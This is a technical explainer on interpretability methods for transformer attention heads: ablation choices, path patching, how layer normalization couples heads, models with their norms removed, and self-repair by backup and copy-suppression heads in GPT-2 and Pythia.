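Li and Janson tested six methods on all 144 heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the Mary and John task. They compared the methods against counterfactual ablation, a form of resampling in which the other text is the same sentence with different random names. Little changes besides the names, so this should cause less confusion than using a randomly chosen text. They measured damage by KL divergence, which is how far the ablated model's probabilities are from the normal ones.

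| Replacement | Average damage | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Mean over counterfactual texts | 0.0412 | 0.833 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 1 |

A rank correlation of 0.59 is low for two methods that are supposed to measure the importance of the same components. Someone who uses a zero-ablation ranking to choose which heads to study could easily start with different heads than someone who uses the reference ranking. The mean-ablation and resample-ablation rankings are closer to the reference, with correlations of about 0.83.

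The sizes of the effects differ even more. For the median component, optimal ablation does 11% of the damage of zero ablation and 33% of the damage of mean ablation, so by this account most of what the usual methods measure is spoofing. But the standard of comparison is a choice, and the people who ran the comparison also invented optimal ablation, which came out best.

Other comparisons cover groups of heads. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Performance fell by 40.6% when the heads' outputs were replaced with zeros and by 36.3% when they were replaced with averages (mean ablation), a difference well within the variation between samples. The choice of replacement seems to matter less when the effect is this large. However, *Thinking Sparks!*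 reports that in pilot tests on reasoning models, mean ablation often barely separated one group of heads from another. It used zeros instead, and treats a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads' complete output.

The choice of ablation method also matters when researchers keep a circuit (the set of components they believe performs a task) and ablate everything else. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) did this with the circuit from the Mary and John task. The circuit recovered less of the full model's performance with resampling than with averages, and averaging over more texts raised its score. Researchers who started with a different method might have chosen a different circuit.

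### Direct and total effects

If the rest of the model then runs normally, all of these replacements measure a total effect, which includes the head's direct effect on the logits and everything that later components do differently as a result.

In the tiny layer, B's direct effect on the logit difference was 1.5. Suppose a later head C contributes 1 when B is present and 0.4 when it isn't. Removing B then lowers the logit difference by 1.5 directly and by 0.6 through C, for a total of 2.1 if the final norm's scale doesn't change. If C instead contributed more after the removal, the total would be smaller than the direct effect.

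To separate such routes, Wang and colleagues developed path patching. They pick a head, a target that it may influence, and two texts, the original and one with three unrelated names. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on both texts and store every head's output.
2. Run it on the original text again, with the chosen head's output from the other text and all other heads fixed at their stored values from the original. Recompute the MLPs and layer norms, and record what the target would now be.
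3. Run the original text once more, insert the recorded value at the target only, and let everything after it respond.
4. Compare the logit difference with that of the normal run, and average over more than 200 pairs of texts.

Fixing the other heads in step 2 blocks every route to the target that passes through another head. If the target is the final residual stream, the result is the head's direct effect on the logits. Patching with this target identified the name movers and the negative name movers. Patching with the name movers' queries as the target then identified the four S-inhibition heads. When all four were patched at once, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John".

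This direct effect is broader than the quantity in direct logit attribution because it includes routes through MLPs. It also compares the head's output with its output on another text. Reproducing direct logit attribution would require replacing the head's output with zeros and freezing the MLPs and the final norm's scale. Two papers can therefore report different "direct effects" for the same head and both be correct.

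The choice of the second text can also reveal which information a head passes on. The S-inhibition heads could be telling the name movers which name to avoid or which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences and let the rest of the model respond. With random names in the same positions, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. With the original names but the first two swapped, it fell to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". A simple formula fits all six combinations they tried, with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference:

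$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

$P$ is 1 if the heads' output points to the right position and −1 if it points to the wrong one. $T$ is 1 for the right name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the wrong name. Position matters more than the name. Zeroing the four heads would have given a single number, which could not separate the effect of position from the effect of the name.

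### Freezing the attention patterns

A method between these extremes freezes only the attention patterns. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, used it to test whether induction heads help models make better predictions later in a text. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes the method as two runs. The first runs the model normally and records every head's attention weights. The second removes the chosen head and makes the other heads use the recorded weights, so the removal can change what later heads copy but not where they attend.

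In a model without MLPs, heads with fixed attention patterns are linear, so apart from the effect of layer norm, removing one subtracts every path that includes it, both the direct path and those through later heads. This no longer holds in models with MLPs, and Olsson and colleagues say they can't be fully confident that head ablations give a complete picture of those models. They consider their ablations good evidence that induction heads are the main mechanism in small attention-only models, but only suggestive evidence for models with MLPs. They also warn that a head can look unimportant when another head does something similar and the final layer norm rescales what is left.

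The four approaches differ in what they allow to change after the removal:

| Method | Later attention patterns | What later heads copy | Later MLPs | Final norm's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Path patching to the logits | Fixed | Fixed | Recomputed | Recomputed |
| Pattern-preserving ablation | Fixed | Recomputed | Recomputed | Recomputed |
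| Full ablation | Recomputed | Recomputed | Recomputed | Recomputed |

Freezing the attention patterns hides some dependencies between heads, as in Elhage and colleagues' test of virtual heads. If a previous-token head is removed but the recorded patterns are kept, the induction head that relies on it still attends to the right place, so the removal looks nearly harmless. Full ablation would show the damage, so a large gap between the two methods suggests query or key composition. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* reports similar results from both methods in its own experiments.

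### What to measure

A sound ablation can still mislead if the score can't reflect the damage. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of Huang's copying examples right and 0% of a set of simple additions, so no ablation can lower its accuracy on the additions. Its accuracy on the copying task falls only if the damage is large enough to make another word the model's top prediction.

Log-probability avoids both problems. The average log-probability of the right answer was −0.83 for copying and −7.44 for addition, and both can rise or fall. Removing the five heads that Huang selected lowered it by an average of 0.412 on the copying task. That multiplies the probability of the right word by about 0.66, which is a substantial drop but may not change any answers.

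Continuous scores can also give conflicting results, even about whether a head helps. Patching the direct route from a negative name mover raises the logit difference in the Mary and John task, so by this score the head was harmful. KL divergence from the normal prediction can only go up, so any change registers as damage. Li and Janson prefer KL divergence because they want to explain what the model does, including the parts that make it worse at the task, but someone who cares about correct answers would choose a different score.

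### Compared with which other heads?

Removing almost any head changes something, so a drop in score means little unless it is compared with the drops from removing other heads. In *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), removing one head in layer 26 of Gemma 4 31B lowered the score on a task by 53 points. The average drop for a head in that layer was 26 points, and three of the other 31 heads caused larger drops than this one. Across five training runs, removing this head always lowered the score more than removing a chosen control head, by a factor of 1.8 on average. The head therefore does seem to matter, but it isn't uniquely important.

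Controls should therefore come from the same layers. *Thought Anchors* (2025) removes as many random heads from each layer as there are studied heads in that layer. The studied heads are concentrated in late layers, so a random sample of the whole model would mix up the role of the heads with the role of the layers. Matching by layer is difficult when the group is large. In the paper's largest test, the studied heads made up more than half of some layers, so the control had to include some of them. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) defines an effect as the score after removing matched random heads minus the score after removing the heads of interest, and measures it on examples that were not used to choose the heads.

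Huang combined these precautions. The study used half of the 200 copying examples to choose the five heads with the largest effects, and the other half to test them. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same in both halves (rank correlation 0.974). On the test half, the chosen heads had an average effect of 0.412, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of either kind reached 0.412, which gives p = 0.001, the lowest value that 1,000 draws allow. These are averages over heads removed one at a time, so they don't show what removing all five together would do.

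It is much less clear whether the heads are specific to copying. The same removals also lowered the log-probability of the correct sums by about 0.27, although the model never gets those sums right. The effects on the two tasks differed by 0.139, which was larger than for most random sets of heads but not convincingly so (p = 0.078). In the one rerun Huang had committed to in advance, with 500 examples per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, the chosen heads passed this test (p = 0.001).

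Four of the five heads in GPT-2 small are in the first two layers, and the fifth is in the last. Wang and colleagues identified none of them as induction heads (5.5 and 6.9) or previous-token heads (2.2 and 4.11) in the same model, although the task tests induction almost purely. This may be because zeroing an early head disturbs everything after it, so early heads rank high on many tasks. Huang doesn't claim that the five heads perform induction and says part of their effect may be general disruption.

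The study is limited by having a single author, two small models from the same family, one division of the examples and one comparison task. It used only zero ablation, the method furthest from the counterfactual ranking in Li and Janson's comparison. Huang lists mean and resample ablation as checks still to do. These limits don't affect the mistake with the output matrix, which follows from the algebra of the layer.

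## How does layer norm tie the heads together?

Direct logit attribution keeps the final norm's scale at its value from the normal run, whereas an ablation lets the scale change. Because the norm divides the whole residual stream by this single number, removing one head can change what all the others contribute to a logit, even if the outputs of every later head and MLP stay the same.

In GPT-2 small, layer norm divides the stream by the standard deviation of its 768 entries, which is proportional to the length of the vector that remains after subtracting the mean. Only the ratio between two scales matters below, so the norm can be treated as dividing the stream by its length. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) describes RMSNorm before an attention layer as a projection onto a sphere, since it keeps the vector's direction and discards its length. The logits also depend only on the direction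 of the final stream. A component can therefore change a token's logit without writing in that token's direction, by turning the stream towards another direction.

### The scale formula

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, worked out how this affects an ablation. They considered a head in the last layer and assumed that only the final norm responds to its removal. This assumption is true in Pythia, a family of open language models whose attention and MLP layers run in parallel, so the last MLP never receives the output of the last heads.

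Write $r$ for the final stream, $S$ for its scale, and $L$ for the direction in which the unembedding reads the right token, with the fixed parts of the norm folded in. The logit is $r \cdot L / S$. Replacing the head's output adds some vector $\Delta$ to the stream and changes the scale to $S'$:

$$\text{logit}' = \frac{(r + \Delta) \cdot L}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\frac{r \cdot L}{S} + \frac{\Delta \cdot L}{S}\right) = \frac{S}{S'}\big(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}\big)$$

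Here $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the original scale. Subtracting the original logit gives

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If the scale stays the same, the first term disappears and the logit changes by exactly $\Delta\text{DE}$, as direct logit attribution predicts. If the ablation shortens the stream, $S/S'$ is greater than 1 and the norm amplifies the whole existing logit, which partly compensates for removing the head. The norm also amplifies $\Delta\text{DE}$, but Rushing and Nanda point out that this matters less because one head's direct effect is usually smaller than the full logit.

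They define self-repair as $\Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$, where DE is the head's direct effect. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. In general, later heads and neurons can also produce self-repair, but in the setting of the formula only layer norm can.

### A worked example

Suppose the final stream is (6, 8), which has length 10, and the logit direction is (10, 0). Head A writes (3, 0), head B writes (2, 4), and everything else adds up to (1, 4). The logit is 6 × 10 / 10 = 6. A has a direct effect of 3, B has a direct effect of 2, and the rest supplies the remaining 1.

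| Removed | Stream left over | Length | S/S′ | Change predicted by direct effects | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 8) | 8.54 | 1.17 | −3 | −2.49 |
| B | (4, 4) | 5.66 | 1.77 | −2 | +1.07 |
| A and B | (1, 4) | 4.12 | 2.43 | −5 | −3.57 |

For A, the formula gives 0.170 × 6 − 1.170 × 3 = 1.02 − 3.51 = −2.49. For B, it gives 0.768 × 6 − 1.768 × 2 = 4.61 − 3.54 = 1.07. B's direct effect on the logit is positive, yet removing B raises the logit. B writes mostly to the second entry, which doesn't count towards this token's logit, so its main effect is to lengthen the stream and shrink the other components' contributions.

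The effects of the removals aren't additive either. The effects of the two single removals sum to a fall of 1.42 in the logit, but removing both heads lowers it by 3.57. In this example, neither head reads the other's output, and no later component compensates for a removal. An interaction between two heads is therefore not enough to show that they communicate or share a function.

There is a rough rule for which way the logit will go. The dot product of each component's output with the stream gives its share of the stream's squared length. Here the squared length is 100, of which A accounts for 18, B for 44 and the rest for 38. For a component with a small output $c$ and direct effect DE, removal changes the logit by approximately

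$$\Delta\text{logit} \approx \frac{r \cdot c}{\lVert r \rVert^2}\,\text{logit} - \text{DE}$$

Removing a component therefore lowers a positive logit only if the component supplies a larger share of the logit than of the squared length. Head A supplies half of the logit and 18% of the squared length, so removing it lowers the logit. Removing head B raises the logit, because B supplies a third of it but 44% of the squared length. The rule gives changes of −1.92 for A and +0.64 for B. The signs are right, but the sizes are wrong because neither head's output is small compared with the stream.

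Direct effects can be even more misleading. A component that writes (0, 4) has a direct effect of zero, but removing it leaves (6, 4) and raises the logit from 6 to 8.32. Another component writes (3, 4) and has a direct effect of 3, but removing it leaves (3, 4), which points in the same direction as (6, 8), so the logit stays at 6.

Apart from fixed offsets, a change of scale multiplies all the logits by the same positive number. This changes the logit difference and can make the model more or less confident, but it can't change which token ranks first, so accuracy stays the same. In the Mary and John task, the formula applies with the logit difference in place of the logit. GPT-2 small's average difference is 3.56, so a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.05 would add about 0.18, not counting the direct effect of removing the head.

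### How much the scale changes in practice

Rushing and Nanda measured how the scale changed when they ablated head 2 of layer 11 (L11H2) in Pythia-160M. They ran the model on one million tokens of The Pile, its training dataset, and kept the 2% on which the head had the largest direct effect. The scale fell on 90.66% of these tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

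Geometry explains much of this. If $m$ is the sum of everything else in the stream and $c$ is the head's output, the squared length of the stream is

$$\lVert m + c \rVert^2 = \lVert m \rVert^2 + 2\, m \cdot c + \lVert c \rVert^2$$

Zeroing the head removes the last two terms. This shortens the stream even if the head's output is at right angles to everything else, and lengthens it only if the output points strongly against the rest. A resampled output adds its own squared length, so resampling mainly removes the alignment between $m$ and $c$. Rushing and Nanda similarly propose that when a head strongly promotes the right token, other components are probably promoting it too, so their outputs point partly the same way. An output taken from another text is unlikely to align with them.

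These percentages come from a favourable case, because Rushing and Nanda chose a head that shows the effect well and the tokens on which alignment should be strongest. They also found heads that behave differently. For one head in the last layer of GPT-2 small, all three ablations changed the scale by similar amounts, while for another, L11H3, zero ablation had a much more extreme effect than the other two ablations.

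The changes in scale are small but they matter. Removing a last-layer head can shorten the stream by around 5%. Even a ratio of 1.02 widens a 10-logit gap between two tokens by 0.2, and in many models a head's direct effect already counts as large above 1. Another last-layer head in Pythia-160M behaved like B in the worked example, in that zeroing it sometimes raised the right token's logit even though its direct effect was positive. Only the final norm could have caused this.

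Rushing and Nanda estimated how much of a head's contribution the final norm restores. They resample-ablated the head, measured the self-repair on each token, and subtracted the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLPs. They attributed the remainder to the norm and divided it by the head's original direct effect on that token. They then clipped these values to between 0% and 100% and averaged them over the 2% of tokens with the largest direct effects. In most of the models they tested, many layers averaged around 30%.

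The 30% is therefore a share of the head's direct effect, although elsewhere in the paper Rushing and Nanda describe it as a share of all self-repair. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 1, and after its removal the model recovers 0.6, of which the norm supplies 0.3. That 0.3 is 30% of the direct effect but half of the self-repair.

The result also depends on capping the values, because extreme ratios would otherwise dominate the average. A token on which the norm made the loss worse counts as zero, and one on which the norm restored three times the direct effect counts as 100%. Rushing and Nanda note that the figure could partly reflect the norm restoring more than the whole direct effect in 30% of cases. They treat it as a sign that the mechanism exists rather than as a precise measurement, which seems right.

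### Can one treat the norm as a constant?

Elhage and colleagues had good reasons to set the scale aside. Multiplying a vector by a number commutes with every matrix on a path, so one can pull the scale out of the product and study the rest of the path without it. If no position vectors enter the stream, as in their models, one can also eliminate the first attention layer's norm by normalizing every row of the embedding table in advance.

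Elhage and colleagues also thought that models might not need a varying scale. After training, batch normalization uses fixed estimates of the mean and variance, so it folds entirely into the neighbouring weights. They expected that models could use it instead of layer norm, despite some practical annoyances, but left training such models to future work.

A researcher can divide a logit on one text exactly by holding the layer norm scale fixed. In the worked example, the direct effects of 3, 2 and 1 sum to 6. But this method fails when the researcher uses those shares to predict the effect of removing a head.

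Replacing the scale with an average over many texts is a stronger assumption. When Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, made the scale constant in every norm of GPT-2 small at once, the model broke beyond repair. Its loss either stayed far above 20 or stopped being a valid number, compared with a normal loss of about 3. This happened even though, according to an earlier finding he cites, the stream's standard deviation differs little from one run to another, except at the first token and at tokens that mark the end of a text.

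Heads in earlier layers also affect the layer norms between them and the output. Suppose that removing an early head shortens the stream at "to" by 5%. Until other components change the stream again, every later head computes a query about 5% longer at that token, ignoring fixed offsets. All its attention scores grow by the same proportion, so the softmax puts more weight on the tokens that already had the highest scores. The later heads' attention patterns can therefore change even if they read nothing that the removed head wrote.

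The norm also hides the stream's length from the components that read it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) calls this "layernorm blindness" and considers it as a possible reason that layers partly reverse earlier contributions. It is probably not the main cause, because the reversal is also strong in OLMo 2, an open model that doesn't normalize the inputs to its layers in the usual way.

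Researchers can exclude the norm's effect from an ablation by removing the head while keeping the norm's scales from the normal run. In the worked example, this gives −3 for A, −2 for B and −5 for both. Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing the norm this way, or avoiding zero ablation, to keep the model closer to its normal states. *Conditional Co-Ablation*, which removed the name movers together with their backups, also includes a frozen-norm control.

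Freezing the norm makes the result of removing a head easier to interpret, but people don't use the model with its norm frozen. A test of whether the model still works without the head should therefore let the norm respond. Freezing the norm is better for measuring what the head itself contributes, because it avoids attributing to the head a change in the scale of other components' outputs. Running both versions shows how much of the result comes from the norm. A study should state which norms it froze, since freezing only the final one leaves the effects of any norms between it and the head.

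### Models without layer norm

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) note in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that batch normalization, which Elhage and colleagues suggested, hasn't caught on in language models, where it performs worse than layer norm. Another approach is to retrain a finished model to work with fixed scales.

Heimersheim did this with GPT-2 small by fixing the norms' scales one at a time and training in between. The loss jumped after each step and then usually recovered. He treated the norm before the values separately from the norm before the queries and keys, because the values were more sensitive. He also gave the first token and end-of-text tokens their own fixed scale, then removed these exceptions near the end. The procedure took about 500 million tokens of text and two hours on one processor. The resulting model was 29.5% accurate on HellaSwag,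 a test of choosing sensible continuations, compared with 30.0% for a model given the same extra training with its norms intact.

Baroni and colleagues extended this to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They added a penalty that encourages the stream to have a similar scale at every position. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, used a gate that gradually shifts all the chosen norms from their usual calculation to a fixed one. The losses for GPT-2 small on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, are close:

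| Method | Loss with norms, after extra training | Loss with norms removed |
|---|---|---|
| Heimersheim | 2.966 | 3.000 |
| Baroni and colleagues | 3.013 | 3.080 |
| Kanavalau and colleagues, final norm kept | 3.013 | 3.058 |
| Kanavalau and colleagues, all norms removed | 3.013 | 3.069 |

Heimersheim's model had a different training schedule, so his figures can be compared only with each other. His model's loss penalty on The Pile was 0.05, which he roughly estimates is equivalent to shrinking a model from 117 million to 93 million parameters. That drop in performance would be large for a commercial product but acceptable for a research model.

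When Kanavalau and colleagues keep the final norm in their model, it still ties the heads together at the output, and the worked example applies unchanged. They show that this norm is harder to remove than the others because, without it, a model that already gives the right token the highest logit can lower its training loss just by lengthening the stream, which scales up all the logits. With a final norm, lengthening the stream doesn't scale up the logits. They could remove the norm safely only by adding a penalty that keeps the stream near a fixed scale.

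Do direct effects match removals in a model with no norms at all? Baroni and colleagues tested every head of GPT-2 small on 1,000 texts of 512 tokens. For each head they calculated the direct effect with the recorded scale (DLA, for direct logit attribution). They then subtracted the head's output from the final stream, applied the final norm afresh, and measured how far the right token's logit fell. Their error measure compares the two:

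$$\text{error} = \frac{\sum_i \lvert \text{DLA}_i - \text{recomputed}_i \rvert}{\sum_i \lvert \text{recomputed}_i \rvert}$$

The error was 49.07% in the original model, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. It was 57.85% in the model with extra training and its norms intact, and zero in the model without norms. (For A and B in the worked example, it would be about 101%.)

An error of about half is large for such a routine calculation. But rescaling also multiplies any offset that all the logits share, and that offset doesn't affect the probabilities. Rushing and Nanda subtract the average logit to remove it. If the 49% comes from raw logits, it may overstate the error that matters for predictions.

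The zero difference follows algebraically because the final step is linear once the denominator is fixed. The match holds only when a head's output is removed from the final residual stream, where no later component is affected. In a full ablation, later heads and MLPs respond nonlinearly, so direct effects can differ from total effects even without norms.

A second experiment suggests that these other nonlinearities matter a good deal. Baroni and colleagues tested a common shortcut that uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing part of the residual stream. On 480 Mary and John texts, the estimates were no more accurate in the model without layer norm, although researchers had suspected layer norm of causing many of the shortcut's errors.

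Removing the norms also made the models overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. This is partly due to a few "confidence neurons" in the last MLP, which have large output weights but affect all the logits about equally. Like the component that writes (0, 4) in the worked example, they act mainly by changing the length of the stream. Replacing any of the three strongest with its average raised the loss of the original model but had no effect on the one without norms. So some components of an ordinary GPT-2 act through the shared denominator, and a direct effect calculated with a frozen scale would miss this.

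The largest model, GPT-2 XL, also failed badly on a few texts. Its average loss on The Pile was 130, although its median loss was close to normal. Filtering out texts with tokens absent from its fine-tuning data brought the average down to 2.40.

Heimersheim argues that treating the norm as linear probably doesn't hide important behaviour, because GPT-2 adapts so easily to fixed scales. This is reasonable evidence about what language models need in general, but weaker evidence about ablations in the original GPT-2, which was trained with the norms in place. Heimersheim acknowledges that nobody knows whether findings from the retrained model carry over to the original, and the confidence neurons are a case where they don't.

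### When the layer normalizes its own output

The norms discussed so far rescale what components read from the stream. Some newer models, such as Muse Glimmer, also rescale what an attention layer writes to it. With $f$ for the attention layer and $x$ for the stream, the main designs are:

| Where the norm goes | Update | Example |
|---|---|---|
| After the addition | norm(x + f(x)) | The original 2017 transformer |
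| On the input | x + f(norm(x)) | GPT-2, the first Gemma |
| On the output | x + norm(f(x)) | OLMo 2 |
| On both | x + norm(f(norm(x))) | Gemma 2 |

The original transformer rescaled the whole stream after every addition, so the stream was never a plain sum of the layers' outputs. Normalizing each layer's input instead keeps the stream a plain sum, and *How Smooth Is Attention?* describes this as the more widespread choice today. Google's first Gemma models normalized only each layer's input (*Gemma*, 2024). *Gemma 2* (2024) reports normalizing the output as well, to stabilize training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) gives a similar reason for moving the norm from the input to the output. Together with a norm on queries and keys, this change reduced a measure of gradient spikes from 0.108 to 0.069.

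An output norm ties together heads that would otherwise be independent. With $o_h$ for the output of head $h$, the layer now adds

$$\gamma \odot \frac{\sum_h o_h}{\text{RMS}\big(\sum_g o_g\big)}$$

to the stream, where RMS is the root mean square of the entries. The heads' outputs still add exactly just after the output matrix, but each one then passes through a denominator that depends on all the heads in the layer.

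The two-head layer from earlier shows how this affects removing a head. Its heads write (2, 2) and (0, 6), which add up to (2, 8), with a root mean square of 5.83. Ignoring $\gamma$, the layer adds (0.34, 1.37) to the stream, of which the first head supplies (0.34, 0.34). Removing the second head leaves (2, 2), with a root mean square of 2, so the layer now adds (1, 1). The first head's contribution has almost tripled, and the layer adds 1 instead of 0.34 to the first entry of the stream, even though the removed head wrote nothing there.

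In OLMo 2 and Gemma 2, removing a head thus also enlarges or shrinks what the other heads in the layer write. Apart from the effects of $\gamma$ and the small constant in the denominator, the layer's output always has the same length, so removing half of the heads doesn't shrink it. Someone who removes many heads from such a layer could see little change in the size of its output until the last head is gone.

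One can still divide the output on a single text among the heads if one includes the norm. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) did this for OLMo 3, which uses the same arrangement as OLMo 2. The ratio of the heads' summed contributions to the real output should be 1. Leaving out the output norm gave a ratio of 3.05, and multiplying each head's output by the norm's actual gain on that token brought it to 0.9999. Llama 3.1, which has no output norm, gave 1.0008 without any correction.

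This correction uses the gain from the normal run, so, like direct logit attribution, it can divide up the layer's output but can't predict what that output will be once a head is removed. To remove only a head's own contribution in OLMo 2, one would have to keep the output norm's denominator at its value from the normal run during the ablation.

Gemma 2 also passes its final logits through a function that keeps them between −30 and 30, so even with every norm frozen, the heads' direct effects add up only to the logit before this cap.

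## Why do later parts of the model make up for a missing head?

Freezing the norms during an ablation removes one reason that a head's total effect differs from its direct effect, but later heads and MLPs also change their outputs because they read from the residual stream. These changes often push the prediction back towards its old value, so removing a head that contributes a lot can have little effect. This compensation is called self-repair, and it is measured as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. Part of it comes from the final norm, and the rest comes from changes in the direct effects of later heads and MLPs.

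Self-repair can also be negative. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by 0.8, self-repair is −0.3, because later components did worse without the head's output. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and don't count it as repair. The signs flip for a head that lowers the correct token's logit. Removing that head should raise the logit, and repair makes the rise smaller.

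The same amount of repair can come about in different ways. Suppose a head adds 1 to the right token's logit, but removing it costs only 0.3:

| What the later component does | Its direct effect in the normal run | Its direct effect after the removal | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erases part of the head's output | −0.7 | 0 | −1 + 0.7 = −0.3 |
| Backs the head up | 0 | 0.7 | −1 + 0.7 = −0.3 |

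In Rushing and Nanda's erasure example, the later component reads what the head wrote and cancels 70% of it, so the head's net contribution is only 0.3, which the ablation measures correctly. In the backup case, the head contributes the full 1, and the ablation badly understates it. The logit changes by the same amount in both cases, so distinguishing them requires looking at the later component's direct effect in the normal run.

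### The backup name movers

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while checking whether they had missed any copies of the name movers. Removing all three had reduced the logit difference by only 5%, so they repeated path patching on the model without them to find out which heads now wrote the answer. Heads that had contributed only slightly before were now the main contributors. The negative name movers lowered the logit difference less than before, and one of them, 10.7, now raised it.

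The eight heads that Wang and colleagues named backup name movers vary in behaviour. Four behave much like name movers in the normal run, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends more to the first "John", and one attends to the second "John" and pushes the output away from that name. The group includes every head that belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2% after the removal, a choice they acknowledge was arbitrary.

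Backup heads are easy to miss in an intact model. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit that included them came within only 0.46. Wang and colleagues then searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the 26-head circuit and the full model differently, and found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the normal logit difference. The full model evidently has other ways to compensate for missing heads that the circuit doesn't include.

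*Conditional Co-Ablation* repeated the removal, replacing the heads' outputs with zeros instead of averages. The margin for the right name changed by 0.28 from 2.57, or about 11%, so the effect doesn't depend on using averages. The paper also tested whether the later heads' response keeps the margin up. It ranked heads by how much more their removal mattered once the name movers were gone, then froze the selected heads at their normal outputs while removing the name movers. The margin fell sharply. This is better evidence of compensation than a rise in the backups' direct effects, which could happen without mattering much to the result.

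The backup heads contribute more when the name movers are missing because the name movers' output normally reduces the backups' attention to "Mary". Without that output, the backups attend to "Mary" and copy her name into the residual stream. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) combined the name movers' output weights with the query and key weights of later heads, and found that when a name mover copies a name, backup heads attend less to that name. This is an example of query composition, in which an earlier head's output changes a later head's queries.

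It is less clear which part of the name movers' output has this effect. McDougall and colleagues tested the direction that raises the logit of "Mary", which a later head could use to detect that the model already predicts the name. They removed that direction from the output of the name movers and head 10.7 before it reached the later heads' queries, with the norm's scale frozen. Most backup heads' contributions barely changed, so something else in the output, which the experiments don't identify, must control them.

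*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) tested two interventions in Pythia-410M on retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text. One removed the heads entirely, and the other only hid their output from selected later heads. Full removal made the backup heads contribute more on average, but hiding the output left their contribution about the same or slightly lower. In that model, at least, the backup heads don't respond only to losing what they read directly from the removed heads. Components in between seem to play a part.

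### Heads with less to suppress

The negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, also make up for missing name movers, although they normally work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues had guessed that they hedge the model's bets. McDougall and colleagues studied 10.7 on OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's training data, and found a more specific role, which they call copy suppression. It has three steps:

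1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love" again.
2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love".
3. It writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The weights support this description. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, attending to a token puts it among the ten that the head suppresses most. When the query is a token's unembedding vector, which represents a prediction of that token, the best-matching key belongs to the same token 95.7% of the time. McDougall and colleagues also ablated everything the head does except copy suppression, and this preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence. Few other heads have been explained as thoroughly on ordinary text.

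Copy suppression accounts for part of the self-repair in the Mary and John task, and it doesn't involve any head taking over another's job. The name movers predict "Mary", so the negative heads attend to "Mary" and lower her logit. Removing the name movers leaves less of a prediction to suppress, so the negative heads lower the logit by less. This offsets part of the loss, as in the erasure row of the table.

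To measure each component's share of the repair, McDougall and colleagues compared its contribution to the logit difference before the removal, $x_c$, with its contribution afterwards, $y_c$:

$$\text{share of component } c = \frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together account for 39% of the net change. Components that got worse after the removal make this total smaller and the other components' shares larger. The paper's text describes removing all three name movers, but the caption of the corresponding plot mentions only those in layer 9. Head 10.7 couldn't have responded to the removal of the third, 10.0, because both are in the same layer.

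A head that suppresses a prediction can also have a backup. If a researcher removes head 10.7, the prediction it would have lowered reaches head 11.10 at full strength, and 11.10 suppresses it more. The ablation then makes 10.7 look less important than it is. Backup name movers hide the importance of the name movers in the same way, except that they raise a prediction instead of lowering it.

Backup heads and reduced suppression can compensate for missing heads at the same time. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one after another. The net contribution of the backup heads rose, while copy suppression weakened and had almost vanished by the tenth removal. Reduced suppression can compensate only up to a limit, because a head that has stopped suppressing can't suppress any less.

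### Erasure by neurons and heads

MLPs can also cancel what a head writes. Rushing and Nanda traced this to individual neurons by removing L10H11, a head just before the final MLP of Pythia-160M. They took the tokens on which that MLP repaired the most and, for each, picked the neuron responsible for the largest share of the repair. That neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit in the normal run and lowered it less after the removal. The MLP as a whole nearly always raised the correct logit, so the neuron's erasure would not have been visible in the MLP's total effect. Rushing and Nanda call this reduction in erasure "anti-erasure".

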